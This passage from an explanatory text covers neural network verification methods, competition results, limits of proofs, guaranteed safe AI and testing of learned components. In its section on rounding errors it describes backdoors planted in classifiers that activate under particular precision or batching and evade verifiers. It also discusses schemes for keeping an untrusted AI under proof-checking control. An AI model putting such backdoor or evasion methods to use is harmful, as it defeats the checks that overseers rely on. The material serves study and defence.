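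The amount of computation and the precision depend on the shapes the verifier uses to describe the sets. In the small network, the inputs fill a square. After the first layer, the possible pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Interval bounds replace this diamond with the box around it, which has twice the area and includes the impossible point (2, 2) that produced the bound of 4.

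Intervals take little more computation than running the network, but their errors accumulate from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this when they used intervals in place of linear bounds for part of the calculation. The final bounds changed by 2.5 to 5.6 in networks with four layers of 256 units, and by more than 700 with six layers. Intervals are therefore best for shallow networks, for networks trained to be easy to verify, and as a quick first attempt.

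A star set follows the true shape more closely. It contains all points of the form

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q.

Here c is the centre, the v's are directions, and the inequality limits how far the set extends along them. The diamond is a star set with centre (0, 0), directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both α's between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps a star set exactly to another star set. At a ReLU that could be on or off, the verifier can split the star in two, which keeps the result exact but may double the computation. It can also enclose both parts in one larger star, which is faster but may not settle whether the property holds.

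*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends star sets to video classifiers, to networks that process graphs such as power grids, and to errors in the weights themselves. Weight errors matter when a company rounds a network's weights to run it on cheaper hardware. In one experiment on a classifier of handwritten digits, the researchers let all the weights in one layer vary by 0.2% of their range, which is about the error from rounding to 8 bits. They proved that 69 of 100 test images would keep a safe classification, whereas an earlier method proved this for 13. The results for the other 31 images are unknown, and the method slows down considerably when the weights in several layers vary at once.

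The same tool can check fairness properties, for instance that a credit decision stays the same when only a sensitive attribute of the applicant changes. It checks them over continuous ranges of inputs, whereas a statistical audit checks a finite list of applicants. Star sets are a sensible choice for these less common properties, or when engineers want to see the whole range of outputs as well as whether the property holds.

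### Linear bounds with branch and bound

The most successful verifiers generalise the straight-line bound from the worked example. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation, because it is already a straight line over that range. The CROWN method starts at the output and substitutes these bounds backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. That is how y turned into x₁ + 2 above.

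The slope α affects how tight the bound is. In the small network, setting α to 1 for both ReLUs gives y ≥ 2x₁, which allows y to be as low as −2. Setting it to 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes with the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train networks. It repeats the backward pass at every step, so it takes longer than CROWN. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that the top two tools in the 2024 and 2025 competitions both relied on it. They also caution that, as with other leading tools, its guarantees hold only up to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

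When the best linear bounds are too loose to prove a property, a further extension, β-CROWN, splits the problem into branches. It includes each branch's conditions, such as z₁ ≥ 0, directly in the calculation of the bounds, so it does not have to solve a separate linear program for every branch. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of branches at the same time.

Verifiers can also split the inputs. If a verifier cuts the range of x₂ in the small network into four equal strips, plain interval bounds give y ≤ 2.5 on each strip, which proves the claim without splitting any ReLU. This works well with a handful of inputs, as in ACAS Xu. With thousands of pixels, there are far too many ways to cut the input, so verifiers split ReLUs instead.

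Two papers from 2026 present ways to reduce the number of branches. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) uses bounds that cover several ReLUs jointly. In the small network, the joint bound h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds for every input and proves the claim without a split, whereas the best separate lines for h₁ and h₂ give only y ≤ 3. Joint bounds take a lot of computation, so the method computes them for only a few selected ReLUs. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more questions on digit classifiers and took 17% less time.

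Elsaleh and colleagues' method reuses a verifier's earlier results when engineers check a series of similar properties, for example to find the largest ε at which a network is still robust. Once the verifier has shown that y cannot exceed 2.5 while z₁ is negative, it can skip that branch when it next checks whether y can exceed 2.6, or when it checks a smaller range of inputs. This made the verifier Marabou up to 1.9 times faster.

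Memory is another constraint, because the standard tools keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose weights alone take up about 4 GB. Computing its bounds required about 27 GB on one GPU, or 13.5 GB on each of two. Splitting the work this way loosened the bounds for deeper networks. A second scheme, which stores the weights in pieces and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it, left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34–39% on networks with wide layers.

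For most networks of moderate size, linear bounds combined with branch and bound are the best method to try first. Tools typically search briefly for a counterexample, then calculate bounds that are quick to compute, and split the problem into smaller cases only if neither step has settled whether the property holds.

### Randomised smoothing

The methods described so far examine the inside of a network and need more computation as it grows. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network, so engineers can use it on classifiers that are much too large for the other methods. It changes the system to classify many noisy copies of each input and return the most common class. To make each copy, the system adds random noise to every number in the input, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

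Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy falls into the most likely class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The reason is that a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how much the probability of any class can change. R is the distance at which, in the worst case, the runner-up draws level.

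Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it from samples. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies of an image as "cat". Engineers can then be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993 and p_B at most 0.007, which gives R = 0.5 × 2.46 = 1.23. If the network classified all of 100,000 copies as "cat", R would rise to 1.91, an increase of only 55% for 100 times as much computation.

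R measures the length of the whole change, so it allows very little change per pixel when the entire image is altered. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.23 covers a change of about 0.022 to each number, or just under 6 levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% in this example, and it applies only to the smoothed classifier. The operator must therefore keep adding noise after release and run the network many times for each decision. The noise usually makes the classifier less accurate. Randomised smoothing is useful when a network is too large to analyse from the inside and the application can accommodate the repeated runs. The *NNV3* tool offers another sampling method, conformal inference, which estimates a range for the original network's outputs and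 attaches a probability to it.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition shows most clearly what verifiers can do, because the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later, the competition had grown to 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks.

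The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the linear bounds and the branch and bound described above. It settled 3,164 of the questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions, however, concern tiny text classifiers with 128 hidden units, and the winner solved all of those. Its share of the remaining questions is 91%, and it varies widely between benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Settled by the winner |
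|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 10 minutes | 68 of 69 |
| Image generator with a checking network | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
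| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generator has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary. Some of the questions about VGGNet-16 allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most of its ReLUs fixed. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and every pixel may change. The vision transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks also exclude questions that a basic form of CROWN could prove easily. The winner's share on these two benchmarks would therefore be higher on an ordinary selection of images.

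An ordering system like the grocery chain's probably resembles the networks for aircraft parts and power grids more than the image classifiers. Airlines can use estimates of a part's remaining life to schedule maintenance. The properties to check for these estimates include monotonicity and rules of the form "if the inputs are in this range, the output must be in that one". The winner proved 45 of the 62 properties and found counterexamples to the other 17. Each counterexample is useful because it gives engineers an input on which the network breaks a stated requirement.

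Current methods are still far from being able to verify large language models. The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. Even VGGNet-16 is much smaller than a language model with billions of parameters.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much of this success depends on branching. It looks for counterexamples and then tries α-CROWN without branching, which settled 46% of all questions. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties on ACAS Xu, but it settled 149 of 150 questions on a set of malware detectors, so an elaborate verifier would have been unnecessary there.

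The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions and received no penalties for wrong answers. It was built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Eight other tools were penalised, including the winner, which received one penalty. NeuralSAT received 94 and nnenum 58. A program can give wrong answers even when the method it implements is sound. An early tool called Agate received 955 penalties, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

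False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a supposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is exposed only if somebody finds an input that contradicts it. A tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties in the vision transformer benchmark, compared with 123 for the competition's winner. This may be a real advance, but the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark's designers had also removed most of the questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may fail to expose an unsound verifier.

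### Certified and ordinary accuracy

A proof of local robustness covers only one image, so researchers assess a whole classifier by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within ε alters the result. Ladner and colleagues give figures for the best image classifiers trained for provable robustness as of 2026. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

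| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

People can barely see a change of 2 levels in 255, but the first classifier's accuracy falls by more than 17 percentage points when it has to withstand every such change. Robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Classifiers trained without this aim classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a developer who wants the guarantee in the first row has to accept several times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

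Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. A wider version of the first classifier has a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 14.3% of the wider classifier's images, and each of these counts as a failure. If the classifier is robust on all of them, its true robust accuracy is nearly 75%. The same calculation for the narrower classifier gives about 73%, so the wider one might be more robust. The 1,433 unresolved images alone took more than 16 days of computing time.

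## What a proof about a network leaves unproved

A verifier proves a property of a network as a mathematical object, but a company runs a program on a particular machine, with data from particular sensors and databases. The earlier inequality for unacceptable behaviour assumed that the proof also holds for the running system. Without that assumption, it needs another term:

P(unacceptable behaviour) ≤ P(the proof fails for the running system) + P(φ is false) + P(ψ is inadequate).

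Better tools can make the new term very small. They do much less about false assumptions and inadequate requirements.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers. But computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

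Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to break properties that a verifier had reported as proved. They started with images on which MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming, had found the network robust, and dimmed each one until the network was only just robust. They then searched within the permitted distance of the dimmed image for the version that the network came closest to misclassifying, and added random changes of less than a millionth of the brightness range to find one where a rounding error changed the classification. They tested 32 handwritten digits and 32 photographs with five ways of running each network, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It succeeded in 32 of 64 cases against a fast method of calculation with larger rounding errors, and in 8 of 64 against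 the most resistant method.

The attack places images at the edge of what the verifier can prove, where few ordinary inputs would fall. Developers might therefore prove a slightly stronger property than they need, but Jia and Rinard warn that this margin guarantees nothing unless someone has bounded the rounding error. If the grocery chain proved that orders never exceed 470 cases, rounding would be very unlikely to push them past the limit of 480 unless someone had built the network to magnify rounding errors.

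Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks of this kind. They gave a digit classifier an extra unit that sums numbers like those above, so the unit's output depends on the precision or order of the additions. That output can switch on a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test digits correctly with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% with 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a single GPU, scored 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten together. All eight verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of those that depend on order, although none of the eight computing set-ups in the study activated the latter.

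Someone has to plant such a backdoor, so the danger is greatest for a company that buys its network from a supplier it does not trust. One remedy is to specify the machine, the precision and the order of operations, and have the verifier follow them exactly. Another is to restrict the network's weights and intermediate results to coarsely spaced values, so that the verifier and the running program get identical answers. Jia and Rinard point out that researchers know less about how to train these restricted networks to be robust.

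### Checking the proof separately

Verifiers also contain bugs, as the penalties in the 2026 competition showed. Some verifiers depend on general-purpose solvers that make numerical errors. Szász and colleagues found that an older attack on those solvers fooled three of the eight verifiers they tested.

A proof certificate reduces the need to trust the verifier by recording its reasoning in enough detail for a small, separate program to check. For the claim y ≤ 2.5 about the small network in the previous section, the certificate could list the cases and the bound that proves the claim in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and repeats the arithmetic. Because it does not have to search for the proof, it can omit the elaborate code that makes verifiers fast and prone to bugs. The drawback is that certificates can be very large, since a proof with a million branches needs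 a million entries.

A certificate can also be valid for the wrong network. Developers usually write a network in a framework such as PyTorch, convert it to an exchange format and give the converted copy to the verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) explains that some conversion tools record only the operations from one run, so they can miss parts of the program that the run did not use. A mistake about how to pad the edges of an image can likewise result in a correct certificate for an unintended computation.

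TorchLean avoids the conversion by defining the network in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Engineers use the same definition to train the network, run it and prove properties of it, and Lean checks certificates from outside verifiers against it. They can interpret the definition with exact numbers, with 32-bit rounding or with intervals. The fast code that runs on a GPU remains outside the proof, so engineers still have to trust it, and TorchLean lists it as an assumption.

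### The system around the network

A proof about a network starts from the numbers the network receives. If a store's database counts stock by the case and the network expects single items, every proved bound still holds, but for the wrong quantities.

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that its onboard software would not fail because of bugs. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) notes that this proof did not cover the physical descent or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. The paper cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

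Closed-loop reachability brings more of the system into the proof. It follows the whole cycle in which a system's outputs change the inputs it receives later. Suppose the chain's network orders tinned soup every night. It sees the recorded stock r and orders f(r) tins, which arrive before opening. A verifier proves that

76 − r ≤ f(r) ≤ 84 − r for every r from 0 to 75.

Engineers assume that customers buy between 20 and 50 tins a day and that the records are correct. After one day, the stock, r + f(r) minus the day's sales, is between 76 − 50 = 26 and 84 − 20 = 64 tins. This is within the range from 0 to 75, so the same calculation applies every following night. The shelf never empties, and the store never holds more than 84 tins.

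The calculation can also account for errors in the records. If theft makes the recorded stock up to 10 tins too high, the lower limit falls from 26 to 16 tins. If nobody counts the tins and the error grows past 26, a busy day can empty the shelf while the database still shows plenty in stock.

A program can monitor whether these assumptions hold. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a simpler backup, with one proof for the combination. In the chain, the monitor could pass the soup order to an older hand-written rule whenever sales exceed 50. Simple ranges are too crude for a system such as a power grid, so engineers look for a barrier function, a quantity that starts below a threshold and can't be pushed above it by any step. Ammann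 suggests training a network to find such functions, because checking one takes much less work than finding one.

### New images and side effects

Even with perfect arithmetic and no bugs, proofs of local robustness rarely apply to new images. The CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified accuracy of 66.0% has proofs for about 6,600 test images. One of these proofs covers a new photograph only if the photograph is nearly a copy of the test image, with each of its 3,072 colour values within 2 levels of the corresponding value. Even an altered version of a test image can fall outside this range, since Jia and Rinard reached the edge of robustness just by dimming their images.

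The 66% is more useful as a test result. If new photographs come from the same source as the test images, a verifier should certify roughly 66% of them, but this estimate can fail under distribution shift. An operator could also run the verifier on every new photograph and set aside any it cannot certify. Certification would show that the classification of a photograph is stable, but not that it is correct, because nobody has labelled the new photograph.

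Robustness has even less to do with side effects. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. In the grocery chain, a proof that one extra recorded sale changes an order by at most two units could also hold for the system that leaves small stores without salads, so it is only weak evidence that an ordering system is safe. Robustness matters more when the instability itself causes harm, for example when an attacker alters a few pixels to make a car misclassify a road sign.

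The ACAS Xu properties are more informative because they cover every input in a stated range, but they concern only the advice the network gives. Whether two aircraft avoid colliding depends on how they fly, so proving that they will requires a model of the aircraft.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to include the outside world in the proof. It calls this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. Each approach gives a system a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model turns the assumptions φ into an explicit mathematical description, and the specification takes the place of ψ.

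The world model must predict the consequences of whatever the AI does, in enough detail to express the specification. To prove a limit on food waste, for instance, the chain would need to model its customers and deliveries as well as its orders. The model must also represent uncertainty, both where engineers know the probabilities and where they do not. In the second case, as with an individual person's reactions, the model lists possible behaviours and the verifier has to check all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues would rather the model include too many possible futures than too few, and they want experts to be able to inspect it.

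The safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, usually as limits on risk. For the chain, it might require that a store have less than a 1% chance of wasting more than 3% of its deliveries in a month. Dalrymple and colleagues would like society to set such limits through collective deliberation. They acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable proxy can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for the proxy. They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no incentive to keep raising its score.

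The verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or prove an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Testing can provide a strong guarantee of this kind only if engineers can calculate how much of the range of possibilities they have not tested.

The guarantee also has to allow for errors in the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

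(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1% a day, that is 97% for a month but only 69% for a year. This is one reason to approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing approval, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In their scheme, an untrusted AI writes a program together with a proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. They consider neural networks too messy to verify, so the programs would generally be conventional code that AI produces from what a network has learned. People would keep control of the specifications, and AI would help make them complete. The scheme relies on the fact that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem. But a program with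 a valid proof can still cause harm if the specification is careless or the proof relies on a bad model.

### Objections and replies

The most prominent critic is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used software-testing library. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates often overclaim. He argues in a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that even a small language model has far too many weights to reason about. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She replies that the approach does not need proofs about those weights, because it checks what the AI proposes to do before letting it act.

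They disagree more sharply about modelling the physical world. Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong. He criticises the idea that DNA synthesis machines should run only with a proof that their products are safe for humans, since biologists do not yet know what much of human RNA does. Dickson adds that a leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

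Ammann answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. It only has to give ranges that contain the truth, as the soup proof did by allowing for any sales between 20 and 50 tins. For viruses, she proposes rejecting every sequence that might produce a protein that helps the virus enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that the full plan is too hard for current methods. In a comment on her post, Omohundro suggests a simpler plan, in which experts would list the permitted DNA sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else.

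Omohundro's version looks far more achievable, but it proves much less. The 2023 paper imagined design software that would produce only molecules "provably safe for humans", whereas with a list the safety of each sequence depends on the experts' judgement. Ranges can also be too wide to be useful. If the chain had to allow for any sales between 0 and 500 tins, no ordering rule could keep the shelf stocked without risking hundreds of unsold tins. Ammann's approach therefore works only where people know enough to choose ranges that are safe and narrow.

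Some of the dispute is about how much the advocates promise. Dickson takes them to promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replies that the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. The 2024 paper's definition allows probabilistic bounds, which supports him, but Tegmark and Omohundro write about making harmful actions provably impossible.

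Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified systems can compete. He expects explicit software to do worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so somebody would still have to manage the risks of the networks people use for those tasks. He doesn't think building AI that only answers questions helps either, because anyone can write a short loop that asks it for the best action and carries out the answer. Omohundro responds that nobody has to give up machine learning, because a network of any size can propose actions as long as it also supplies a proof that they meet the specification.

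That reply works only for tasks that somebody can specify formally. Ammann accepts this limit and considers the approach unpromising for chatbots but better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and similar fields with a solid scientific basis. One critic, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, complains that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that the world needs it. This is a serious problem if guaranteed safe AI is meant to address the risks from general-purpose systems, but it matters less for a company that wants guarantees about its stock orders.

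The guarantee is conditional on the world model, so it makes sense to monitor whether the model still fits after the system is released. The same critic says that monitoring would be pointless if the developers really had a guarantee, but that is true only of an unconditional guarantee.

### ARIA's programme

ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

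Both aims have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled plans to develop specialised AI for the programme because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a second round of projects on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

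According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency was funding eight projects with £22 million by December 2026 to test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. In an earlier project, closer to organisational planning, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

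ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress, not to failures in modelling, so the change does not settle the argument about physical systems. But the programme will now produce less evidence on the point critics doubt most. The assumptions behind a proof are much easier to state and check in software.

### When AI writes the proofs

Few organisations used to attempt proofs about software because writing them took so much expert labour, but AI is removing that obstacle. *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* describes more than 12,000 tasks in which a language model receives a specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports the same figures and adds that success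 at the easier task of verifying existing programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These results are from 2025, and models have since become much better at mathematics.

An AI-written proof can be trustworthy even if the AI is not, because a small program can check it. Tegmark says such a checker is 300 lines of Python. Dalrymple notes that a proof checker is also harder to cheat than a set of tests, since a program must be correct in every case, not just the tested ones. This protection disappears if the AI can also weaken the specification.

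Making proofs easier to produce changes the inequality at the start of this section only modestly. Suppose engineers keep the earlier figures of 5% for φ and 10% for ψ, and add 3% for a proof that does not hold for the running system. Flawless proofs about the exact program in use would reduce the total from 18% to 15%. Ammann expects that as proving scales up, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people examine them.

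When a machine does the work, engineers can repeat a proof under weaker assumptions with little extra effort. The soup calculation still works if daily sales can reach 70 tins, since 76 − 70 leaves 6 on the shelf. Allowing this wider range of sales makes φ less likely to be false.

People can also reuse specifications for common kinds of harm. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a prototype that automatically attaches conditions to every dangerous operation in a program, which the language model must then prove, so users do not have to write any formal logic. In a case study on file access, the resulting code provably avoided a common flaw that lets attackers reach files outside a permitted folder. This works because nearly everyone wants that protection. A standard list would not include more specialized requirements, such as a minimum supply of fresh salads in small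 grocery stores.

AI can also help find such omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise specifications and to produce cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the grocery chain, a tool might generate a week in which the system meets every written requirement but the small stores run out of salads every second evening. The managers would still have to decide whether that week is acceptable.

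## Testing a learned component

The grocery chain cannot prove that the network meets the 3% waste limit just by examining it, so it has to run the network on examples. The order of the tests matters because a flaw in an early step makes the later results unreliable. For instance, if the test data are contaminated, good scores for every type of store mean very little.

### An independent test set

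Engineers first set aside data that the network will not see in training. The simplest way is to pick examples at random. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) write in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a good score on this data supports a claim about average performance on future data from the same source.

The main danger is data leakage, in which the network receives information about the test answers that it would not have in use. Suppose the chain assigns each store's record for each day at random to training or testing. If there was a heatwave on 14 July, that day's sales from about 80 stores might go into the training data and those from another 20 into the test. A network that receives the date can learn that 14 July was busy and do well on the 20 test stores, but in use it will have no sales figures from the day it is predicting.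 The chain should instead train on the years up to 2024 and test on all of 2025, so that the test covers every season. If it plans to open new stores, it should also keep some stores out of the training data.

Individual inputs can leak too. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. In use, the network would help doctors make that judgement, so they would not have drawn the marks yet. Engineers can catch such leaks by asking when each input was recorded and checking how far the score falls without it. They should also search the test set for copies of training examples.

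Another common mistake is to use the test set repeatedly. If a team scores 20 equally good versions of a network on it, and chance moves each score independently by about half a percentage point, the top-scoring version will look about 0.9 points better than it is, on average. The team should choose between versions on separate data and keep the test set for the version it chooses.

### Results by subgroup and condition

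An average can hide a failing group, as it did when the chain's small stores ran out of salads every second day. Engineers should report results separately for each kind of store, each kind of product and each scenario in the operational domain, such as a promotion or a heatwave. They can use the hazard analysis and suggestions from the people affected to decide which groups to include. They should also report results for combinations of groups and scenarios, because a network may do well in small stores overall and on public holidays overall but fail in small stores on public holidays.

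Accuracy measured on a small group is noisy. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy on different skin types. One type had only 109 test images, too few for a reliable comparison. For the larger groups, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured how much the ten versions differed on random groups of the same size. For one type, with 798 images, the versions differed more than they did in about 97% of the shuffles, so chance was an unlikely explanation. For another, with 437 images, 29% of the shuffles produced differences at least as large.

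Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If each of the chain's 100 stores has a 5% chance of looking bad by chance alone, about five will. The engineers should test those stores again on fresh data before they change anything.

### Shifted data

The next step is to test the network on data that differ from its training data in ways that the chain expects to meet. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, give accuracies for networks on ordinary test sets and on sets in which half of the examples were shifted:

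| Test set | Handwritten digits | Film reviews | Android malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 87.6% | 99.2% |
| Half corrupted, for example by noise | 92.1% | 75.0% | – |
| Half from the following year | – | – | 96.3% |
| Half from a different collection | 92.8% | 78.9% | 84.5% |
| Different mix of classes | 99.0% | 88.0% | 97.8% |
| Half altered to fool the network | 50.1% | 42.9% | 57.3% |

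Half of each test set is ordinary data, which hides part of the drop in accuracy. If the malware detector still classified 99.2% of the older apps correctly, it classified only about 93.4% of the following year's apps correctly, and its error rate was more than eight times as high on the newer apps. Changing the mix of classes did little harm, and it slightly raised the score for digits and reviews.

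Testers often choose data shifts that are easy to produce over those that are likely to occur. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 26 papers on selecting test inputs. Eleven used inputs altered to fool a network, only two used data from a naturally different source, and none changed the mix of classes. A retail chain, for example, should begin with changes that its buyers and store managers expect, such as a price rise or the closure of a rival shop. If one of these has happened before, the engineers can keep those weeks out of the training data and test on them. Otherwise they have to alter the records by hand, which tests only the change as they imagine it.

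### When nobody knows the right answer

In software testing, an oracle is a way to decide whether an output is correct. There is often no oracle for a model that decides how much stock a store should order. If a store ordered 40 salads and sold them all, nobody can tell from the records whether it should have ordered 41 or 60. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, this oracle problem affects many machine learning models and optimisation algorithms.

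Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing outputs with each other. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used it. The tester states a metamorphic relation, which *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on testing reinforcement learning agents, defines in essentially this form:

if rᵢ(x, x′), then rₒ(f(x), f(x′)).

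Here x and x′ are two inputs, rᵢ is a known relation between them, and rₒ is the relation that should then hold between their outputs.

For example, a tester at the chain takes the record of a real night on which a store had 30 tubs of yoghurt and the network ordered 50 more. The tester copies the record, adds 10 fresh tubs to the stock and leaves everything else unchanged. The extra stock does not change how much yoghurt customers want, so the store still needs 80 tubs in total. The order should therefore fall to 40, but the network orders 48.

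That order meets the chain's monotonicity requirement, because it is smaller than 50. But the store would now have 88 tubs for the same expected sales, so at least one of the two orders is wrong. The tester can tell this without knowing the right order for either night. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) points out the same advantage for software that locates people's limbs in images.

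One possible cause is that managers used to build up stock before public holidays, and the network learned to treat a full shelf as a sign of high demand. This pattern holds in past data, so the ordinary test score would not expose the problem. Once the network places the orders itself, a full shelf will more often mean that sales have been slow, and the network will add to the waste.

The relation can be tested on any night in the records. With 200 long-life products, 100 stores and 365 nights, a program can check 7.3 million pairs without any labelled answers. The tester still has to make sure the relation is true. If the 10 extra tubs were due to expire the next morning, the order should not fall by 10.

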